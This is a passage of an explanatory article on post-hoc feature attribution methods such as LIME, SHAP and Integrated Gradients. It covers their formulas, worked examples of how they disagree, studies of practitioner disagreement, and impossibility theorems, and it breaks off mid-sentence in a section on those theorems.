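# Evaluating Post-Hoc Explanation Methods: Why LIME, Integrated Gradients and Similar Methods Lack an Agreed Test

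## What LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute, and why their answers are hard to check

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards, without changing the model. People want such accounts because most current models, especially neural networks, contain too many numbers for anyone to trace how they reach a decision. A lender may have to tell an applicant why a model turned down a loan. A doctor may want to see which symptoms led a program to predict flu before acting on the prediction. A developer may suspect that a classifier with excellent test results has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that would fail on slightly different data.

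An attribution, also called a feature attribution or salience, is one of the most common forms of post-hoc explanation. It is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. The features may be pixels, table columns or, for text, tokens, which are the words and word pieces that a language model reads. Three of the best-known attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2016 and 2017. Researchers still have not agreed on a test of whether the scores are right, and the tests in use often rank the same methods differently. These problems come partly from the formulas that the methods use to compute the scores.

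### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Let $f(x)$ stand for the model's output on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, reduced to one number such as the probability of the label "positive". The simplest attribution is the plain gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network gives all $n$ partial derivatives, so the method takes little compute.

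In a text model, each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of many numbers, so the gradient for that token is also a vector. The method has to reduce that vector to a single score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists how earlier authors did this. Some took the mean of the components, others the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), and others the length of the vector (the L2 norm).

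Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the feature:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where a coefficient times its feature value is exactly what that feature adds to the output. For a token, the product is the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give the input a score of zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

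Integrated Gradients is their remedy. The analyst first picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The next step is to draw a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and compute the gradient at many points along it. The score of a feature is its average gradient on the line times the distance the feature has travelled:

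$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. In the flat example, the slope is 1 along half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the other half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in output. With the exact integral, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so users can check whether they took enough points by comparing the sum of their scores with this difference.

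### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that needs only the model's outputs. For a text, it works as follows.

1. Describe the text by a mask $z$, a row of ones and zeros for which words are present. The original text is all ones.
2. Make a large number of copies, each with a random subset of the words missing, and run the model on every copy.
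3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear function to the outputs by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{w_0, w} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i \Big)^2$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. LIME limits how many words can have non-zero coefficients so that the explanation is short enough to read. For images, it scores patches of similar pixels instead of words, and removes a patch by turning it grey.

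Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, the scores miss anything the model responds to that the mask cannot express. For example, no set of present and absent patches can show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear function that describes it well. They suggested reporting how well the linear function fits so that users can see when this happens. The random copies also introduce error, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the resulting uncertainty.

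### SHAP

SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Adding feature $i$ to that set changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, its marginal contribution. The Shapley value averages this difference over all sets that lack $i$:

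$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added.

With 20 features there are already about a million sets, so for longer inputs software has to estimate the average from a sample. Most models also cannot run on an input with missing features, so someone has to decide how to represent a feature that is absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. Since that expectation is hard to compute, they allow the features to be treated as independent and the missing ones to be filled in with values from other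 examples. This can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a forty-square-metre flat with nine rooms in a model of house prices.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values used in SHAP if one replaces its distance-based weights with a particular set. These weights are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's original weights by rule of thumb, and those weights do not produce Shapley values.

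### Two words, two models

An example small enough to work by hand shows how the methods differ. Suppose only two words in a review can affect a model's output, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. Model OR outputs 1 if at least one of the words is present, and Model AND outputs 1 only if both are. The review being explained contains both words, so both models output 1.

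Integrated Gradients needs a function that is also defined for inputs between 0 and 1. The formula $ab$ matches AND on all four combinations of the words, and $a + b - ab$ matches OR. Along the straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the slope of AND with respect to $a$ is $b$, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The slope of OR with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which falls evenly from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5. The slopes with respect to $b$ have the same averages.

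Each word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. In the OR model, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. In the AND model, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both models.

If all four masks are used with equal weights, LIME scores a word as the average output when the word is present minus the average output when it is absent. For $a$, this is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in OR and $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ in AND.

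Now delete one word from the review and run the models again. OR still outputs 1. AND drops to 0.

| Procedure | Each word in OR | Each word in AND |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at the input | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, four masks, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in output after deleting the word | 0 | 1 |

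The methods disagree because they measure different quantities, not because of an arithmetic error. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the rise in output, from 0 for an empty review to 1 for the full one, among the words, so two words with symmetrical roles get half each. Deletion measures how much the output changes when one word is removed and the other stays. Its results add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, so they cannot be shares of that rise. The plain gradient agrees with deletion here only because the formulas for OR and AND are linear in each word separately. The flat function above shows how much the two can differ.

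The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the scores, because removing one word is enough to reverse the decision of AND, while reversing OR requires removing both. A reader who sees 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell which model produced them. The models differ in how the words interact, which a list with one number per word cannot show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe more generally, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that people who read explanations off a heat map assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not dealt with interactions.

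Deletion is not a reliable standard for judging the other methods. In the OR case, it gives both words a score of zero, so a reader would conclude that neither contributed to the output, even though the output would disappear if both were removed. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, calls the removal of single tokens "ground truth", while warning that it creates unnatural inputs.

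Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients credits the first number with the whole output of 1, because that number is always the smaller on the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, because the output stays at 0 unless both numbers change from their baseline values. The researchers call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

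### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two standards for judging explanations such as these lists. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with the input, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. If a heat map highlights "dull" and "lifeless" in a film review, most readers will find it convincing, whether the model used those words or relied on the director's name.

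In many settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous than a nonsensical one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge would be more likely to distrust a nonsensical explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. If people knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only reflect what they find convincing. Comparing scores with the words human annotators marked as the reason for a label has the same problem, since the annotators marked what a model ought to use. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a fake explainer that highlights random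 content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the explanations have no connection to the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg include Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that mix the two standards, understandably, since it counts better agreement with human intuition as an advantage of SHAP. Such agreement is useful if the goal is an explanation that people can follow. But it is weak evidence about the model, because an untrustworthy model is one whose reasons would surprise us.

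Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as binary. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This advice is sensible, but it makes measurement harder because degrees of faithfulness require a scale, which they leave others to construct.

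### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its predictions with labels that people have assigned to the examples. Attributions have no such labels, because training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the data, and nobody records which words the network comes to rely on. Bastings and colleagues list substitutes that researchers have used for this missing ground truth, including human reasoning, gradient information, changes in the predicted probability and simpler stand-in models. These substitutes led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use.

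Suppose an attribution for a photograph of a butterfly puts weight on the leaf underneath. The method may be wrong, or the model may really use the leaf, and the heat map looks the same in both cases. Blanking out the highlighted pixels doesn't settle the question, since the score may fall merely because the network was never trained on pictures with holes. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished these possibilities, so they turned to axioms instead.

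One way to check an explanation method is to test it on models simple enough to read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, then checked how many of those features LIME recovered. LIME recovered over 90% of them on two sets of product reviews. This experiment tested faithfulness, which was rare at the time. But people can read such simple models without LIME, and its success on them is only indirect evidence of how faithfully it explains a neural network with millions of parameters.

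The word "importance" is also ambiguous. A feature may be important because a small change in it would change the output, because removing it would lower the output, or because it receives a large share of the output's difference from some reference point. The OR and AND examples show that these meanings can differ even with only two words. A test built on deletion will favour methods that approximate deletion, so Integrated Gradients may score low on it only because it computes something else.

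Then there are the settings. The tie at 0.5 in the table depends on several of them:

- LIME normally gives more weight to copies close to the original. If each deleted word halves the weight of a copy, every word scores 1/3 in OR and 2/3 in AND.
- Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear function without the constant $w_0$, whereas Lundberg and Lee include one. Equal weights and no constant give 2/3 in OR and 1/3 in AND, so the order of the two models flips.
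- Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through AND from a different baseline. Starting from $(1, 0)$, a review that already contains the first word, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first word and 1 to the second.
- The formula $a + b - ab^2$ agrees with OR on all four combinations just as $a + b - ab$ does. Integrated Gradients from zero now gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$, purely because the two formulas differ at points between 0 and 1 that no review can occupy.

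When Integrated Gradients is applied to a language model with a zero vector as the baseline, a word's score depends on how the network behaves at points on the line between that vector and the word's embedding, even though those points need not correspond to any word.

Bastings and colleagues had to compare six versions of the plain gradient and nine of LIME for one language model, BERT. In one of their examples, a sentence from a film review, the L2 norm of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input both gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer could have cited this sentence as evidence that the classifier relies on the names of film people, or as evidence that it doesn't. Some of the disagreement may arise because a norm is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted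 label can get the highest score from the norm and the lowest from a signed method.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that the question of which explanation is correct usually has no answer, and that choosing a method amounts to choosing axioms. That seems right for a heat map with no stated purpose, but too strong when someone has a definite question. Someone who wants to know what removing a word would do can remove it and see, and 0.5 is the wrong answer to that question for both models.

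### Persuasion by example

The papers that introduced these methods relied heavily on attractive examples. Sundararajan and colleagues printed photographs next to their heat maps and judged, on plausibility, that Integrated Gradients brought out the distinctive features of the image better than gradient times input. They judged translation the same way, noting that the method attributed the German "morgen" mostly to the English "morning" and that the results made intuitive sense.

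Other examples in the same papers are stronger evidence because someone could check them against the data or the code. LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as influential words in a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup messages with 94% accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and that 99% of those belonged to the atheist group. In a chemistry network, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, and an inspection of the architecture revealed a flaw that explained the identical scores. These examples establish that the methods can lead a developer to a real fault, but a handful of chosen cases is not enough to estimate how often the methods mislead developers.

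In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation to replace it. The most demanding tests explanations in a real application, for instance by measuring whether doctors making diagnoses catch more errors. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and scores explanations by a formula. They considered this kind most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the formula's scores correlate with something useful.

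They were concerned with whether explanations help people, which is different from whether explanations are faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg's fake explainer would pass some of these tests. But a few of the simplified tasks are relevant to what the model computes. In one, the experimenter shows a person an input, the model's output and an explanation, and asks what would have to change for the output to be different. Given the review with two words and the scores 0.5 and 0.5, that person couldn't tell whether to delete one word or both.

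## How often the methods disagree, and what practitioners do then

The film review in which LIME and one gradient method put "eastwood" at opposite ends of the list could be a rare case. To learn how often practitioners meet such conflicts, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements. The team recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the percentages describe specialists and not, for example, developers who run only SHAP and therefore have no second explanation to compare.

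The interviewees typically compared the top five to ten features and did not care whether the raw scores matched. All but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Most said that two explanations disagreed if their top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, for instance whether salary ranked above credit score.

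### Six measures of agreement

From these answers, Krishna and colleagues built six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model denied a loan, and a positive score means that the feature pushed towards denial:

| Feature | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.50 | 1 | −2.0 | 1 |
| Salary | −0.40 | 2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Debt | +0.30 | 3 | +0.8 | 4 |
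| Age | +0.20 | 4 | +0.4 | 5 |
| Savings | −0.10 | 5 | −1.6 | 2 |

The ranks don't depend on the signs. Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features of each list. With $k = 3$, these are bankruptcy, salary and debt for A, and bankruptcy, savings and salary for B.

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists. Bankruptcy and salary do, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts only features that appear in both lists at the same position. Bankruptcy is the only one, which gives 1/3.
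- Sign agreement counts features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Only salary does, so this is also 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. No feature has both, so it is 0.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient over a set of features that the user chooses, here all five. With $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big) = 1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.
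- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Savings changes places with salary, debt and age, and the other seven of the ten pairs keep their order, so it is 0.7.

The same pair of explanations can score anywhere from 0 to 0.7 depending on the measure, so "low agreement" means little unless the measure is specified. Rank agreement is especially strict. If B had put one new feature at the top and otherwise kept A's order, every shared feature would have moved down a place and rank agreement would be zero. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby positions and found higher agreement.

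### Measurements on tables, text and images

The team compared six methods: LIME, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a LIME-style regression, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. For methods that depend on sampling, they used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than is usually recommended, so random error is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

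Their first dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features for each, such as age and number of prior offences. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American judges, had rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods' feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical.

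Feature agreement was higher, but on this dataset that is almost no evidence of consensus. The researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would score 0.71 on average, just under the 0.75 threshold below which the researchers considered disagreement non-trivial.

The plain gradient did agree closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but pairs that mixed the two groups agreed poorly. This is unsurprising because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline, and the other two methods don't. The same pattern held even for logistic regression. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may err differently.

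They also suspected that more features would mean more disagreement, because the methods often agreed less on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features than on the defendant data. Results on two larger tabular datasets, one with 128 features, only partly supported this. Overall agreement did not change drastically, though LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

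For text, the team trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences, to sort news sentences by topic. They compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The paper treats this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features. That overstates the disagreement, because these measures also count a word as a disagreement when both methods place it in the top 11 but at different positions. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with roughly 0.25 for random lists. KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.113, compared with 0.273 for LIME.

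The plain gradient and gradient times input had been one of the conflicting pairs in the defendant data, so practitioners can't assume that methods that agree on one dataset will agree on the next.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring superpixels, which were regions outlined in the dataset's annotations. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The two pairs differ in both method and feature size, so the gap can't be attributed to feature size alone, although coarser features may well produce agreement.

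### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 12 of whom had also given interviews. Of the 25, 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and the rest worked in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts explaining why the neural network had rated a defendant as high risk. For each pair, they had to say whether the charts agreed and, if not, which one to rely on.

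In 68% of the answers, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the cases, so this figure is not an estimate of how common disagreement is. It is also unclear how they chose them, because they write in the main text that they picked cases with high disagreement, but in an appendix that they picked those with the highest rank correlation.

Participants declined to pick either explanation in 38% of cases, some because they wanted to see the feature values or ask an expert. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theoretical basis or more recent publication. Another third were that one chart better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants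 in industry favoured SHAP even more than academics did.

None of these reasons is evidence about the network. Choosing by intuition is the most worrying because it favors explanations that look plausible. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which might point to biased data. If the network did rely on race, a reviewer who preferred a more sensible-looking chart would discard the one that showed the problem.

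The researchers also asked participants what they did at work when explanation methods disagreed. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements, and three of the other five had not really paid attention to whether methods disagreed. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as choosing their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to decide, and two would try a metric, such as one for faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore represents 12 people.

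A more recent survey suggests that many people still choose methods this way. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) questioned 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations, about 70% of them academics, for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. When asked why they had picked their method, 53% of all respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

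The most common way respondents checked explanations, at 44%, was to compare them with expert knowledge, which again tests plausibility. Some 35% used a quantitative metric. Almost a quarter had not checked correctness, and most of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Yet 76% said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found data scientists enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The researchers did not ask about conflicts between methods, so their survey doesn't show whether people now encounter fewer of them.

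### What a disagreement proves

Two conflicting rankings can both be correct only if they measure different things. For example, suppose a model's risk score is three times the number of missed payments plus the number of open loans, and an applicant has one missed payment and ten loans. The gradient is 3 for missed payments and 1 for loans, so missed payments rank first. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 3 to missed payments and 10 to loans, so loans rank first. The gradient shows that one more missed payment would raise the score by more than one more loan would, while Integrated Gradients shows that loans account for 10 of the applicant's 13 points.

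Relying on a favourite method is therefore a poor way to settle a conflict. The applicant who wants to know what to change and the auditor who wants to know where the 13 points came from need different lists. Krishna and colleagues similarly recommend defining the goal of the explanation first, then choosing the method that best meets it. They cite follow-up work by Tessa Han and others, which found that all six methods fit a linear function to the model near the input, but over different neighbourhoods and with different penalties for error.

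Disagreements between methods can affect claims about whole models as well as explanations of single predictions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) examines how much heat maps for chest X-rays change when developers continue to train a network. The researchers measured the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after the further training, on 2,430 images that all three of their networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a heat-map method for image networks, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With the related method Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643. The third network came last with both methods, so a caption in the paper overstates the change by calling it a "complete reversal". A manufacturer could still advertise either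 InceptionV3 or DenseNet201 as the more stable of the two by reporting only one method.

Elangovan and Ting want anyone who claims that a model's explanations are stable to either name the method or check several, though they don't require the methods to agree. Naming the method seems safer than checking several, because methods can agree and still leave out what the user needs to know. This happened with the OR and AND models, and it would always happen with two programs that rank features alphabetically.

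### Training models so that the methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose to remove the conflict by changing the model. During training, they penalise a neural network for disagreement between two explanation methods $E_1$ and $E_2$ as well as for wrong predictions:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big]$$

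Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the correlation between the ranks of the two sets of scores, and $p$ is the correlation between the scores themselves. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the emphasis between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement. Its stated aim requires a minus.)

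The researchers used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the pair, because methods used in training must be differentiable. On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the two rose from 87% to 96% on examples the network had not seen in training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was part of the penalty, also rose, from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ grew, by less than two percentage points in a test on electricity data. The networks stayed more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets.

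The training does make the methods agree more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that this does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but they think consensus can serve as a sanity check and increase trust in the explanations. The sanity-check claim is hard to accept, because agreement between two methods is at best weak evidence that either is right, and it is weaker still once a developer has trained the network to produce it. Retraining also doesn't help explain a decision that has already been made, because it produces a different model. An applicant turned down by the old model needs an explanation of the old model.

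A better argument for the method is that it may make the network simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues expect that an easy way for a network to satisfy the penalty is to keep its slope constant along the path from baseline to input, as a linear model does. The gradient at the input would then also describe what happens further away. That would be a real gain, but the loan example shows that even a perfectly linear model can produce two rankings once Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes by distance. The researchers leave out this step when they describe Integrated Gradients. A developer who wants a simpler network can measure directly how close it is to linear instead of relying on agreement between explanations.

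## What can be proved about attribution methods

Researchers can argue from axioms, which are properties that a good attribution ought to have, instead of comparing methods with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey favour this approach because a proof about a method holds for every model and dataset, unlike a good result on one benchmark.

### What the axioms guarantee

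Write $\phi_j(f, x)$ for the score of feature $j$, and $\mu$ for the baseline, which may now be a whole distribution of examples, as in SHAP, instead of a single input. Completeness then requires the scores to add up to the output minus its average over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity concerns additive models, in which the features do not interact and the output is a sum $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Each feature must get the score it would get if its own term were the whole model:

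$$\phi_j(f, x) = \phi(f_j, x_j)$$

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP satisfies both axioms, at least in the common version that fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Integrated Gradients also satisfies both if the model is smooth enough. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient do not satisfy both. The plain gradient gave a score of zero to an input that had raised the output from 0 to 1.

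Together, the two axioms fix every score in an additive model. Applying completeness to the single term $f_j$ gives

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

so all complete and linear methods agree on such models. But the formula contains only the value of $f_j$ at the input and its average over the baseline. It has no term for how $f_j$ behaves just above or below $x_j$, which is what an applicant needs to know before trying to change $x_j$.

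Completeness and linearity do little to determine the scores for models with interactions. A method could give additive models the usual scores and, for every other model, credit the first feature with the whole difference, and it would still satisfy both axioms. A symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features with interchangeable roles, would exclude that method. But Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy symmetry and still give the OR and AND models identical scores.

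### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such scores can answer the questions people use them for. One question, known as recourse, is whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the output. Another is whether the model responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They cite Ruishan Liu and others, who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall result.

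They treat each question as a choice between two hypotheses about what the model does when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and follows some rule $h$, which turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If $F_0$ is the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and $F_1$ the set for which the alternative is true, then

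$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f, x))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f, x))$$

Specificity is the user's lowest probability, across the models in $F_0$, of correctly keeping the null hypothesis. Sensitivity is the user's lowest probability, across the models for which the null hypothesis is false, of correctly rejecting it. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1 - \tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can achieve a higher sum.

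The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values more than $\delta$ away from its value at the input, and the baseline must put some weight on those values. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size that use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, meet this second condition.

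A model with one feature is enough to see the idea of the proof. An applicant earns 50 thousand, the baseline is an income of zero, and the question concerns incomes between 40 and 60 thousand. Three models give the following outputs, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 40 | Output at 50 | Output at 60 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
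| B | 0 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

Completeness determines the scores in the last column, because income is the only feature and must receive the whole difference between the outputs at 50 and 0. The score is 50 in both A and B, even though a higher income would help the applicant under A and hurt under B. In C the score is zero, even though the output responds to income between 40 and 60 exactly as it does in A.

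If a rule rejects "rising" with probability $p$ when the score is 50, it does so for both A and B, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours near the input by adjusting the slope of the straight pieces further out until both models get the same score. If the baseline is a distribution, the adjustment changes the average over it, so some of the distribution's weight must lie outside the range near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding terms for other features leaves the score for income unchanged.

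The plain gradient distinguishes A from B because the slope at 50 is 1 in one and −1 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds when the question concerns a small enough change, and that complete and linear methods can fail even then. The gradient can also fail for larger changes.

The theorem assumes features with a continuous range, though the researchers expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The masks that LIME and SHAP use for text give each word only two values, present or absent, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

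### Contrived models and trained networks

Model B is a strange way to score loans. Because the theorem is about each rule's worst case, a rule could fail by this standard even if it worked for nearly all real models. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with a result about averages and with experiments.

The average result concerns models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. It states that, at $x = 1$, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models, provided that the average of $X^n$ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. However, the printed proof omits the average of $X$ over the baseline. The claim holds if that average is zero, but not in general. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, which meets the condition, the signs differ for only about 2%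 of the models.

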